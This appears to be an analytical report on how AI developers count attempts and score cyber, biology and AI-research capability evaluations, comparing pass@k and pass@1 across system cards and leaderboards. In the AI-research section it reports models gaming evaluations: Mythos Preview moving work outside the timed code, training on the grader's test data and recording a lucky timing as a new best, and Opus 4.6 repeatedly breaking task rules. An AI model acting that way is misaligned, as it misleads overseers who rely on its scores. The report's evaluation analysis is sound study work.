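The UK institute reported both pass@1 and pass@5 on its expert-level tasks. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@5 of any model the institute had tested, 90.5%, but the second-highest pass@1, 66.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 71.4% at pass@5 and 52.4% at pass@1. The percentages and their margins of error are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, so GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 at pass@5 would be four tasks. The institute says that GPT-5.5's top ranking is within the margin of error.

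One of the institute's ranges is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 1 of 10 attempts, the best result by any model was 3 of 10, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex never completed it. On its own range, OpenAI would record both 1 in 10 and 3 in 10 as a pass. Because the institute reports the number of successes, readers can see that GPT-5.5 succeeded only once and that the difference between one success and three is too small to rank the models.

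Irregular's results show an even wider gap between the two ways of counting. Its CyScenarioBench has 11 long attack scenarios. GPT-5.5 solved seven of them, or 64%, with an average success rate of 26%. GPT-5.4 had solved five with an average of 9%. By the solved count GPT-5.5 was 40% better, and by the average rate it was nearly three times as good. (In March, OpenAI had given GPT-5.4's average as 11%. Irregular had tested a near-final version then, so the 9% may come from a later run.)

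For several of the models, Irregular also reports the cost per success, which is the total cost of a model's runs divided by the number that succeeded. For GPT-5.2-Codex this was $5.90 on challenges about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and $32.80 on simulated network attacks. The figure is useful when retries are cheap and success is easy to recognise, because it doesn't depend on a choice of k. It doesn't show how many failures a defender would see.

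Irregular's scores aren't directly comparable across models either. Irregular allowed GPT-5 up to 50 turns on each challenge and GPT-5.2 Thinking up to 1,000. GPT-5 averaged 35% on vulnerability challenges and GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 83%, but some of that gain must come from the longer attempts.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 0.56 on average in Apollo's sabotage tests and 0.74 for the best of ten attempts, below GPT-5.3-Codex's 0.88. It doesn't specify whether the 0.88 is an average, which would make the gap 0.32, or a best of ten, which would make it 0.14.

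### Refusals in the biology scores

The biology question sets are largely those OpenAI used in mid-2025, and the text of the four cards from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.4 Thinking still gives no attempt count for any set. On the test of tacit laboratory knowledge, whether a model beats the expert consensus of 80% now depends on how OpenAI scores refusals. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77%, but it exceeds the consensus if refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI says the same is true of GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking.

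Counting refusals as wrong understates what a determined user could learn, since they can reword the question and ask again, but counting them all as right overstates it, because the model would have got some of them wrong. A model that answers 90% of the questions and gets 80% of those right scores 72% if refusals count as wrong and 82% if they count as right. If the refused questions are no harder than the rest, its real accuracy is 80%. OpenAI rightly publishes both scores for the tacit-knowledge test.

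In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI does state the scoring rule, pass@1, for a test of designing DNA sequences that particular gene-regulating proteins will bind to. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 12.82%, GPT-5.5 13.82% and GPT-5.5 Pro 16.5%. Pass@1 may be too strict here, because a laboratory can order several designs and test them all, which makes pass@10 more relevant. GPT-5.5's pass@10 could be from 14%, if its successes are concentrated on a few of the tasks, to 77%, if they are spread evenly.

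### Five successes in sixty

OpenAI's hardest self-improvement test is OpenAI-Proof Q&A. Its 20 problems, such as an unexplained drop in a model's performance, each delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day. The model being tested has to find the cause using the code and records from the time. GPT-5 scored 2% at pass@1, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 8% and GPT-5.2-Codex 8.33%.

The scores are not all multiples of 5%, so OpenAI must have made more than one attempt per problem on the 20 problems. Three attempts at each would fit all the scores, with one success in 60 for GPT-5 and five in 60 for each of the other two models. OpenAI says that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "makes meaningful gains" over GPT-5 on this test. If these counts are right, a gap at least this large in the newer model's favour would occur about one time in ten even if the two models were equally good, and more often if successes cluster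 on a few problems.

Pass@1 also does not show how many of the problems the models can ever solve. Five successes could come from two problems or from five problems, a quarter of the set. A research team can usually test a suggested cause by fixing the bug and seeing whether the problem goes away. Being able to test suggestions this way is a reason to report pass@k here as well, under the rule OpenAI set out in 2024 for its coding interview.

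OpenAI continued to define the MLE-bench score as "pass@1 or pass@n" until December. In March it dropped the phrase and defined success only as winning at least a bronze medal. It said that GPT-5.4 Thinking did significantly better than the comparison models, but did not say how many attempts each model had.

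## Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI kept pass@12 for its hacking challenges into 2026, while Anthropic moved its main cyber scores from pass@30, which counts any success in 30 attempts, to averages over single attempts. In February, Anthropic still reported most of its hacking results for Claude Opus 4.6 as pass@30. By April, all the results of its own cyber tests on Claude Mythos Preview were averages. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, largely because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws.

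| Test | Opus 4.6, February | Mythos Preview, April |
|---|---|---|
| CTFs built with outside experts | solved at least once in 30 | no scores |
| Cybench | pass@1 and pass@30, 37 challenges | pass@1 from 10 attempts, 35 challenges |
| CyberGym (reproducing known vulnerabilities) | pass@1, one attempt per task | pass@1, one attempt per task |
| Firefox 147 (exploiting known browser bugs) | not reported | share of 250 attempts |
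| Long-form virology | "max of 5" | test unchanged, rule not restated |
| Virology questions with images | mean | no rule given |
| Biological sequence design | not reported | mean of 8 attempts |
| SWE-bench Verified, hard problems | mean of 10 trials | not reported |
| AI research tasks | 30 trials, mostly the best run | best run or mean, depending on the task |

### Two perfect scores on Cybench

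Anthropic's later figures show no difference in how reliably Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solve Cybench tasks. AI World gives the impression that Mythos Preview was more reliable, reporting that Opus 4.6 reached about 100% at pass@30, "eventually getting there given enough tries", and that Mythos Preview then reached 100% on the first attempt.

The corrected scores in this table come from *Section 3*, the notes on the Mythos Preview card, which transcribe a chart.

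| Model | First published pass@1, 37 challenges | First published pass@30 | Corrected pass@1, 35 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 79% | not given | 89% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 100% | 96% |
| Opus 4.6 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Mythos Preview | not tested | not tested | 100% |

Opus 4.6 achieved perfect scores on two different measures, pass@30 in February and pass@1 in April. Between the two results, Anthropic found that its grader had marked some successful submissions as wrong, and warned that the new numbers might not match the old ones. Mythos Preview had 10 attempts at each challenge and the other three models had 30.

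Anthropic also dropped two challenges, but that can't explain the whole increase. If the 35 challenges were all among the original 37, and Opus 4.6 had nearly always failed the two that were dropped, its 93% would have risen to 99% at most. Opus 4.5's 79% would likewise have risen to 84% at most, well short of 89%.

A grader that rejects correct answers lowers pass@1 but hardly affects pass@30. If it rejects 7% of them at random, a model that solves every challenge on every attempt will score 93% at pass@1 and 100% at pass@30. Those are exactly the scores Anthropic published for Opus 4.6 in February, so the model may already have been close to perfect then. (OpenAI's grader had the opposite fault in 2024, when it passed replication runs that should have failed.)

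Cybench stopped distinguishing between models at pass@30 before it did at pass@1. A model that solves each challenge in only 14% of attempts scores 99% at pass@30, so scores had little room to rise by the time models became reliable. Anthropic's results for Sonnet 4.6 show the same pattern on its wider set of CTFs. Only pass@1 on Cybench still separated Sonnet 4.6 from Opus 4.6. On the wider set, the two models solved the same number of challenges in all five categories with published results: 13 of 13 in web, 16 of 18 in cryptography, 5 of 7 in breaking into remote software, 6 of 6 in reverse engineering and 5 of 5 in networks.

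By April, pass@1 on Cybench couldn't separate the best models either. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 of its attempts, and Opus 4.6's score, rounded to two decimal places, implies at most five failures in 1,050. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about its strongest models.

### No reason for the switch

Anthropic didn't explain why it now led with pass@1 on Cybench, or why it cut the attempts from 30 to 10 for Mythos Preview. In October 2025 it had argued that repeated trials better represent a motivated attacker, and nothing it published with these two models contradicts that. The most likely reason for the switch is that every recent model was getting a perfect score at pass@30.

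In February, Anthropic scored both web and remote-software CTF challenges at pass@30, but its reasons for including them would have supported a more selective change. It says that attacks on web applications are "more forgiving" because attackers can test them locally and failure has minor consequences, so even a moderate success rate could help attackers. It says that models need consistent success at breaking into remote software, partly because real systems resist repeated intrusion attempts. By that argument, pass@30 is reasonable for web challenges, but pass@1 is better for remote software.

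The switch didn't change any formal limit, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, but it would have mattered a great deal under the older rules. In 2024 Anthropic's cyber threshold required success in "1 of 5" attempts, and in early 2025 it used pass@30 to decide whether to run harder tests. If a developer sets a threshold at half of all challenges, a model scored at pass@30 reaches it when it succeeds in 2.3% of attempts at each challenge. At pass@1 it needs 50%, about 22 times as much. A developer that changes its scoring rule therefore has to reset its thresholds, or a model could become far more dangerous before it triggers a review.

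For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied more on how the model performed against real software. The company also says its decision to restrict access didn't come from the policy.

### CyberGym and Firefox

In CyberGym, the model has to reproduce vulnerabilities from a general description of each one. Anthropic runs each of the 1,507 tasks once. Opus 4.5 scored 51.0%, Opus 4.6 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83%.

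One attempt per task is enough here because there are so many tasks. Randomness in the attempts causes a standard error of at most 1.2 percentage points in Opus 4.6's score. Mythos Preview's 16-point lead is far too large to be explained by this randomness, but Opus 4.6's lead of about two points over Sonnet 4.6 could easily be luck.

A reader who goes back to Anthropic's posts from 2025 could get a very misleading impression of progress on this test. Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.7% in October with 30 trials and no cost limit, almost exactly what Opus 4.6 scored with one trial in February. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic gives Sonnet 4.5's pass@1 as 29.8%, so the newer model had more than doubled the comparable score. (The October post gave 28.9% for Sonnet 4.5 under a $2 limit. One of those two numbers may have its digits swapped, or Anthropic may have run the test again.)

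In the Firefox test, the model gets 50 categories of crash in an old version of the browser and has to turn one into a working exploit. Anthropic ran five trials from each category, 250 in all, and gave half marks for partial control. According to *Section 3*, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 72.4% of trials.

Almost every successful run in the 250 trials used the same two bugs, whichever category it started from, so the test came close to giving the model one problem 250 times. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, full success fell to 4.4%, though the share of trials with at least partial success stayed at about 85%. Reporting only whether the model succeeded at least once in 250 trials would have hidden the drop, because it did so both with and without the two bugs.

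Anthropic also reported that, according to outside testers, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of their private cyber ranges from start to finish. Anthropic's summary doesn't include the number of attempts. A first completion can mean one success in ten attempts, as it did in the UK institute's results for GPT-5.5.

### ExploitBench and its trials

The at-least-once rule was in use again by May. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results for Anthropic's models on three harder tests, two of them by academic groups.

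ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, covers 41 now-fixed vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A program, rather than a person or language model, checks each attempt for 16 capabilities grouped into five tiers, the highest of which is arbitrary code execution. For the higher tiers, the program runs the exploit several times with the computer's memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that depends on one lucky arrangement fails. This tests whether the exploit is reliable, not whether the model is, since a model might need six attempts to write an exploit that then works every time.

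Each attempt can last up to 300 turns. There are two variants, Baseline and Nudged. In the Nudged variant, the scaffold prompts the model to wrap up when it nears the limit and to continue if it stops early. Each model gets six trials per vulnerability, three in each variant.

The leaderboard gives the highest tier a model reached in three trials (best-of-3) and the average number of capabilities across all trials. Cheng and colleagues' headline result is that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. This figure combines the two variants, so a vulnerability counts if any of six trials succeeded.

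The 21 vulnerabilities could represent between 21 and 126 successes in 246 trials, a success rate of 8.5% to 51%. The average number of capabilities narrows this range only slightly, because it combines full exploits with partial progress.

No other model executed code on any of the 41 vulnerabilities with the same scaffold. Six failures on a single vulnerability are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to 39%. But a model with an average success rate much above 1% would be very unlikely to fail all 246 attempts across the set. The gap between Mythos Preview and the other models is therefore real, though the at-least-once rule makes its size hard to judge.

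ExploitGym, the second test, has 898 tasks and a two-hour limit. An attempt succeeds if the model captures a flag and a second model judges that it used the intended vulnerability. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. Counting any route to the flag raises the scores to 226 and 36, and lowers the ratio between them from about ten to about six. Cheng and colleagues don't say how many attempts each model had.

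Anthropic helped develop the third test, SCONE-bench, which measures how much simulated money a model can steal from 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). It uses the best of eight trials. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. Much of that lead arose because only Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts. On one of them, every other model failed all eight trials. A model with a 10% chance of success per trial would fail all eight 43% of the time, so a large part of another model's shortfall could be bad luck on one valuable contract.

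Anthropic now reports these tests regularly. It lists ExploitBench, ExploitGym and Firefox 147 among the cyber tests in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and says that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5, released in July, on almost all of them. Some published ExploitBench scores are based on three trials and others on six, so only scores based on the same number of trials should be compared.

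### Biology: the best of five and the mean of eight

Anthropic kept the "max of 5" rule from 2025 for the two long-form virology tasks. It also reports the highest score from several versions of the model. If it tests three equally able versions, the published score is effectively the best of 15 attempts.

Even with this generous rule, scores on the first task have not risen. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89, Opus 4.5 0.845, Opus 4.6 0.79 and Mythos Preview 0.81. The differences are probably mostly noise. If single attempts vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, the gap between the best-of-five scores of two equally able models has a standard deviation of about 0.095. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview fall on either side of Anthropic's 0.80 threshold, but a difference of 0.02 is almost no evidence of which is more capable. Both scored well above the threshold on the second task.

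For Mythos Preview, Anthropic no longer says "max of 5". It says it didn't modify the tests, so the rule is probably the same.

Anthropic has also changed how it words its result on the DNA synthesis screening test. In 2025 it reported that no model had fully succeeded in any trial. In 2026 it says that no model could design fragments that "reliably" met both main requirements. Read literally, the new wording allows for an occasional success, which would matter because one target is enough to reach the high-concern threshold. Anthropic doesn't give the number of trials.

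A new test in the Mythos Preview card has much clearer rules. In the task, provided by Dyno Therapeutics, the model studies a small set of measurements, predicts how well other RNA sequences will work, and designs better ones. Anthropic made eight attempts with each model and compared the mean score with the results of 57 people, using their 75th percentile and their top score as benchmarks. Mythos Preview passed the 75th percentile but not the top score in both prediction and design.

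The second benchmark is strict because it compares the model's average with the best of 57 people. A model with the same spread of scores as those people would average near the middle of the group, while the best of its eight attempts would typically beat about 89% of them. The mean is still a sensible choice for prediction, where a user can't tell which of eight answers is right. For design, the rule already gives some credit for repetition within an attempt, because it scores only the best sequence that the person or model proposes, as a laboratory would if it could test several.

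In a trial of how much Mythos Preview helps people write a protocol for recovering a virus, changing the threshold mattered more than the attempt rule. Anthropic had looked for a mean of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18. In February, after consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considered more representative of the obstacles people would meet in practice. Participants using the model averaged 4.3 failures, and five runs by the model alone averaged 4.0. Both averages would have met the old threshold but did not meet the new one. The best solo run, with three failures, wouldn't have met it either.

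### AI research: thirty trials, then a survey

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic says it runs 30 trials of every autonomy test and in most cases reports the highest score. In 2025, it left out the number of runs for most of its AI research tasks.

Anthropic also defends using the maximum. It found several faults in its test setup, including grading failures and problems with how models submitted their work, but argued that with 30 trials these wouldn't change the overall picture. This holds for faults that make good runs fail. If a model succeeds in 10% of trials and faults spoil a fifth of those successes, its average drops by a fifth, but its chance of at least one success in 30 trials falls only from 96% to 92%. The argument doesn't hold for faults that reward bad runs, because a single wrongly rewarded run can set the maximum. Opus 4.6 repeatedly broke the rules in two parts of a task about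 speeding up low-level code.

Results on that task also show how poorly a maximum can represent typical performance. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 did substantially better than earlier models, and its average speedup was above the 100× threshold. But its best run with the standard scaffold reached 190×, below both Opus 4.5's best of 252× and the 200× mark that Anthropic equates with eight hours of expert work. An experimental scaffold raised Opus 4.6's best to 427×.

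On a forecasting task, Opus 4.6 crossed the threshold for the medium variant in a single trial. On several other tasks, the average or median was also above the threshold, so the choice between best and typical runs no longer mattered.

Anthropic still required an average above 22.5 over ten trials on the 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, and Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24. Ten whole-number results can't average 21.24, so Anthropic must have used a different number of trials or left out some runs.

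Mythos Preview found new ways to cheat. In the task of speeding up language-model training, it moved the work outside the part of the program that the grader timed. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded flagged runs and had people check every top-scoring run, which is the right safeguard when the score is a maximum. But the training task's score is an average, and for an average, excluding cheating runs is more generous than scoring them as zero, as METR does. If 6 of 30 runs cheat and the other 24 average 50×, excluding the 6 gives a score of 50×, while scoring them as zero gives 40×.

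Anthropic also describes a case from its own daily work. After optimising a program, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded a time about two standard deviations faster than usual as a new best. If the times follow a bell curve, 160 repeats have a 97% chance of producing at least one time that fast.

By this point, the task scores had little effect on Anthropic's decisions. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the thresholds, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Five initially said it could or probably could. Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent. When Anthropic followed up with the five, each either had been thinking of an easier threshold or became more pessimistic. Anthropic then reported the result as 0 of 16. It doesn't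 describe following up with the 11 who had said no, so the follow-up could only lower the count.

For Mythos Preview, one of 18 people thought the model could already replace such a researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months' work on its scaffold. This time Anthropic published the answers without following up, though it suspected that follow-up would have lowered the numbers. It based its decision mainly on staff's experience using the model, and said it was less confident than it had been for any earlier model.

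## Which published comparisons the differences undermine

By the spring of 2026, the three developers were scoring their main cyber tests differently. Anthropic averaged single attempts, OpenAI reported pass@12, and Google DeepMind had most recently counted a task as solved if any of 75 attempts succeeded. Leaderboards, news articles and the developers themselves still put scores like these side by side. Converting a pass@k into a pass@1 requires the success rate on each task, but a published pass@k does limit what the pass@1 can be.

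### From pass@k back to pass@1

Let S be a model's average pass@k over the tasks in a test, and let P be its average pass@1. P can't be higher than S, because k attempts at a task are at least as likely to produce a success as one attempt. The two are equal if the model solves each task either always or never, because repeating a task then doesn't change the result.

The lower limit comes from the shape of the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises steeply while p is small and then flattens. If a model is better at one task and equally worse at another, it gains less pass@k on the first than it loses on the second. For a given P, pass@k is therefore highest when every task is equally hard. So S is at most 1 − (1 − P)^k, and rearranging that gives the lower limit on P:

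1 − (1 − S)^(1/k) ≤ P ≤ S

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.5% on Cybench with ten attempts, so its pass@1 could be anything from 13.5% to 76.5%. The lower limit is one minus the tenth root of 0.235, the share of tasks it didn't solve. The table gives the corresponding limits for the other scores that developers have used to show progress.

| Model and test | Published score | Lowest possible pass@1 | Highest possible pass@1 |
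|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Cybench | 35.9% at pass@10 | 4.3% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cybench | 76.5% at pass@10 | 13.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5, professional CTFs | 27% at pass@12 | 2.6% | 27% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, professional CTFs | 76% at pass@12 | 11.2% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard challenges | 6 of 12 in 100 attempts | 0.7% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard challenges | 11 of 12 in 75 attempts | 3.3% | 92% |

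These limits treat each published score as exact. With only 12 challenges, as in the Gemini rows, they are rough.

On CTFs, real models have tended to score well above the lower limit. When US AISI gave four models ten attempts at each Cybench challenge, their pass@1 was between 63% and 82% of their pass@10. If Sonnet 4.5 followed the same pattern, its pass@1 would be between 48% and 62%. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks benchmarks relevant to AI takeover, lists Sonnet 4.5 at 55%. That is probably a single-attempt score, because the site's figures for GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet match the single-attempt results in the original Cybench paper.

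The pattern doesn't hold for long attacks. On Irregular's 11 attack scenarios, GPT-5.5's average success rate was about 40% of the share of scenarios it solved at least once, and GPT-5.4's was about 20%. Because no fixed factor converts pass@k to pass@1, comparing one model's pass@1 with another's pass@k shows which is ahead in only two cases. The first model is ahead if its pass@1 is higher than the second's pass@k, and behind if its pass@1 is below the lower limit for the second's pass@1.

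### Newer and older models from one developer

Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5 the same number of attempts at the same 37 Cybench challenges, so the number of attempts can't have produced Sonnet 4.5's lead, but it does affect how large the lead looks. At pass@10, Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly more than twice as high as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while in TakeoverBench's figures it scored 2.75 times as high (55% against 20%).

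The attempt count matters almost as little in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o with o1-preview, but the other changes could matter more. Since pass@12 is at most 1.2 times pass@10, o1-preview's 43.0% on high-school CTFs would have been at least 35.8% with GPT-4o's ten attempts, compared with GPT-4o's 19%. However, if all the challenges were equally hard, o1-preview would have needed a success rate of only 4.6% per attempt to reach its score, compared with 2.1% for GPT-4o. Doubling the rounds of tool use could conceivably account for much of that difference, and OpenAI had also changed the challenges. In US AISI's test, where both models had the same limits, o1-preview led GPT-4o by 7 percentage points at pass@1 and 5 at pass@10, so the improvement is real, though its size is uncertain.

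OpenAI announced a rise from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Axios repeated it. The two models probably had the same attempt rule, and the rise depends more on the length of each attempt. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), compaction lets the newer model work over millions of tokens in a single task.

A long attempt can contain several fresh starts, so it is somewhat like several attempts. If every challenge were equally hard for GPT-5, it would need about 54 attempts to raise its score from 27% to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 76%. Each of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's attempts would then have to be equivalent to four and a half of GPT-5's. This isn't absurd, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could use up to ten context windows in an attempt.

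But equal difficulty is the assumption most favourable to that explanation. If GPT-5 had no chance of solving a quarter of the challenges, no number of attempts would get it to 76%. The newer model still leads at pass@12, but it is uncertain how much of that lead reflects greater skill at hacking.

In the published Gemini comparison, the model that solved fewer hard challenges had more attempts. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts at each challenge and solved 6 of the 12 hard ones, while 3 Pro had 75 attempts and solved 11. Even if the 6 came from a version of 2.5 Pro that had only 50 attempts, another 25 could add at most 15 percentage points to its chance of solving any one challenge, or an expected 1.8 challenges across the 12. The gap between the models is five challenges, or three if the two that 3 Pro solved by shortcuts don't count.

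Luck is also an unlikely explanation. If 3 Pro solved the same six challenges as its predecessor and five more, all five differences favoured it. The chance of that would be 1 in 32 if the two systems were equally good. So the attempt counts don't undermine the claim that 3 Pro did better, though its extra tools and longer attempts may account for much of the gain.

### Scores from different developers

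Comparisons between developers can be wrong for more reasons, because the setup, the questions and the version of the test often differ along with the attempt rule. In the table, "reversed" means the models swap places under the same attempt rule, and "unaffected" means no plausible correction for attempts would change their order. Some of the pairs come from published tables, and others are comparisons a reader could easily make from two system cards.

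| Comparison | Mismatch | Who benefits | Possible size | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini | solved at least once, against one run | Claude | 24 to 27 points | reversed, by a narrow margin |
| Cybench: Mythos Preview and Grok-4.1 Thinking | pass@1, against an unstated rule | Grok, if either | too small to matter | unaffected |
| CyberGym: GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5 | rule not given beside the scores | unclear | larger than the gap | uncertain |
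| CyberGym: GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | rule not given beside the scores | GPT-5.5, if either | none if both are pass@1 | probably unaffected |
| ExploitBench: Mythos Preview and the rest | none with the shared scaffold | neither | none | unaffected |
| ExploitGym: GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview | possibly different rules for valid flags | GPT-5.5, if either | 8 points | uncertain |
| Irregular's attack scenarios: GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview | solved at least once, against an average | GPT-5.5 | 38 points | reversed, by a narrow margin |
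| SWE-bench Verified: o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | empty patches and 23 tasks left out | mostly o1-preview | a few points | probably unaffected |
| Virology troubleshooting: GPT-4.5 and Sonnet 4 | apparently different formats | GPT-4.5 | about 18 points | uncertain |
| ProtocolQA: recent OpenAI and Google models | free text, against multiple choice | Google | tens of points | uncertain |
| RE-Bench: Gemini 3 Pro and human experts | best of 16 attempts | Gemini | a third of the scale or more | uncertain |

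### Cybench

Anthropic reported in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 44% of its Cybench challenges at least once. Princeton HAL's *Cybench Leaderboard*, which lists the number of runs beside each score, has 3.7 Sonnet at 17.5% and OpenAI's o3-mini at 25% from a single run. A reader who compared Anthropic's 44% for Claude with HAL's 25% for o3-mini would put Claude far ahead, but o3-mini is ahead when both scores come from HAL. TakeoverBench also has o3-mini slightly ahead, at 23% to 20%.

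One of those leads is three challenges and the other is one, so another run could reverse them again. We can safely conclude only that Anthropic's 44% isn't evidence that Claude was better at hacking.

A model's score can also vary when the number of attempts is the same. With one attempt, o1-preview scored 10% in the original Cybench paper, 20% on Princeton HAL's leaderboard and 25.8% in US AISI's improved setup. That 16-point range is wider than many of the gaps people use Cybench to measure.

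AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) traces progress from GPT-4o's 12.5% to Mythos Preview's 100%. Both scores are for single attempts, so the overall rise holds. Mythos Preview would have scored 87.5% even if it had failed all five challenges that Anthropic left out, and GPT-4o scored only 19.0% with US AISI's longer limits. But the last increase, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, disappears with Anthropic's corrected pass@1 scores, which are 100% for both models.

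LLM Stats' Cybench leaderboard has only two entries, Mythos Preview at 100% and xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking at 39%. The leaderboard doesn't list how many attempts Grok had, but extra attempts could only have raised its score, so giving both models the same number would leave the gap the same or widen it.

### CyberGym and the harder exploit tests

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists CyberGym scores of 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 in the same table row, with no attempt count beside them. If the 81.8% were pass@2, GPT-5.5's pass@1 could be as low as 57%, and Opus 4.7 might be well ahead.

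Differences in the number of attempts probably don't undermine GPT-5.5's lead of almost nine points on CyberGym. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which collects public cyber results from many developers, treats all its CyberGym scores as pass@1, meaning one attempt per task. If they are, the lead is too large to be luck, since the test has 1,507 tasks.

The scores are much closer in The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*, where a table lists GPT-5.5-Cyber at 85.6% and Mythos 5 at 83.8%. The difference is about 27 tasks. With one attempt at each task, chance alone could produce a gap that large, in either direction, up to about one time in six.

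Other details of the setup can easily outweigh it. Epoch uses 74% for Opus 4.6, following a note in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic had published 66.6% in February. That change for one model is four times the gap between GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5. Epoch also estimates that about 5% of the vulnerabilities have descriptions too vague to identify them, and suspects that the strongest models have in effect reached the ceiling. The Decoder's headline may be right, but these scores don't establish it. (Its table also has a row for "Claude Opus 4" at 73.1%, which is the score OpenAI gives for Opus 4.7, a much newer model.)

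ExploitBench is the best-controlled of these tests, because the main results all come from the same scaffold and attempt rule. Anthropic ran its own models, but Cheng and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators checked the transcripts. Mythos Preview executed code on 21 vulnerabilities. The only other model on the public scoreboard to execute code did so on two, using a proprietary scaffold. Even if that scaffold used many more attempts, they would have helped the other model, so they could not explain Mythos Preview's lead.

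ExploitGym results are harder to compare. The Decoder's table lists a score of 25.95% for GPT-5.5, or 233 of the 898 tasks, but no score for Mythos 5. A reader might use Mythos Preview's result from Cheng and colleagues instead, but they give two, equivalent to 17.5% through the intended vulnerability and 25.2% through any route. GPT-5.5 is well ahead of the first figure and practically level with the second. To rank the models, a reader would need to know which flags OpenAI counted, how long it let the model run and how many attempts it made.

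The benchmark's creators told Epoch that perhaps 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities can be exploited in the required way, so Epoch divides the number of solved tasks by 65% of the total. This raises Mythos Preview's score from 17.5% to 27%. The correction is reasonable when applied to every model, but the corrected figure is not comparable with OpenAI's uncorrected 25.95%.

### An index built from mixed rules

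Epoch combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Most scores are pass@1, but the smart-contract test is pass@8, OpenAI's CTFs are pass@12 and OpenAI's cyber range is pass@16. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Mixing rules in this way does limited damage because Epoch's general method estimates how difficult each benchmark is as well as how capable each model is. If every model on a benchmark gets 12 attempts, the benchmark simply looks easier. Errors arise when models on the same benchmark have different rules or tasks. Epoch avoided one such error by treating OpenAI's CTFs before and after the July 2025 rebuild as two benchmarks.

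Epoch's comparison may contain two other mismatches. On ExploitBench, Epoch takes the better of the two variants for each vulnerability, but it got Mythos Preview's results from the website instead of the full run data. If the website's figures average the variants, the rule favours Mythos Preview's rivals and slightly understates its lead. On the smart-contract test, Mythos Preview's 100% comes from Anthropic's newer set of 12 contracts, while the other models' scores appear to come from the older benchmark of 405. That mismatch could favour either Mythos Preview or its rivals.

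Neither problem undermines the main conclusion, because Mythos Preview also made big gains on ExploitGym and on the UK institute's simulated networks. The exact number of months is much less certain, as Epoch's wide interval suggests.

Irregular's attack scenarios are also in the index, and Epoch checked with Irregular that scores from different developers are comparable. Mythos Preview averages 29.2% and GPT-5.5 averages 26%, but OpenAI also reports in its card that GPT-5.5 solved 64% of the scenarios at least once. Comparing that 64% with Mythos Preview's 29.2% would wrongly rank GPT-5.5 higher, though the three-point gap between the averages is tiny on 11 scenarios.

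Epoch enters Gemini 3 Pro on the same benchmark at 0%, using Google DeepMind's result of no end-to-end solutions on 13 challenges. The attempt rule doesn't affect this score, because if the true pass@k is zero, the pass@1 must be zero too. But Irregular's set has 11 scenarios and Google DeepMind's has 13, so they may not be quite the same test.

### Software, biology and research

On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% and OpenAI's final o1-preview scored 41.4%. OpenAI ignored empty patches unless every try was empty, which can only have helped o1-preview. OpenAI also left out 23 of the 500 tasks, but even if o1-preview had solved them all, it would have scored 44.1%, still about five points behind. The differences in counting therefore don't explain Claude's lead, although the two models also had different scaffolds. Anthropic's later safety results on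 this benchmark cover only 42 to 45 hard problems, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's scores on nearly the whole set.

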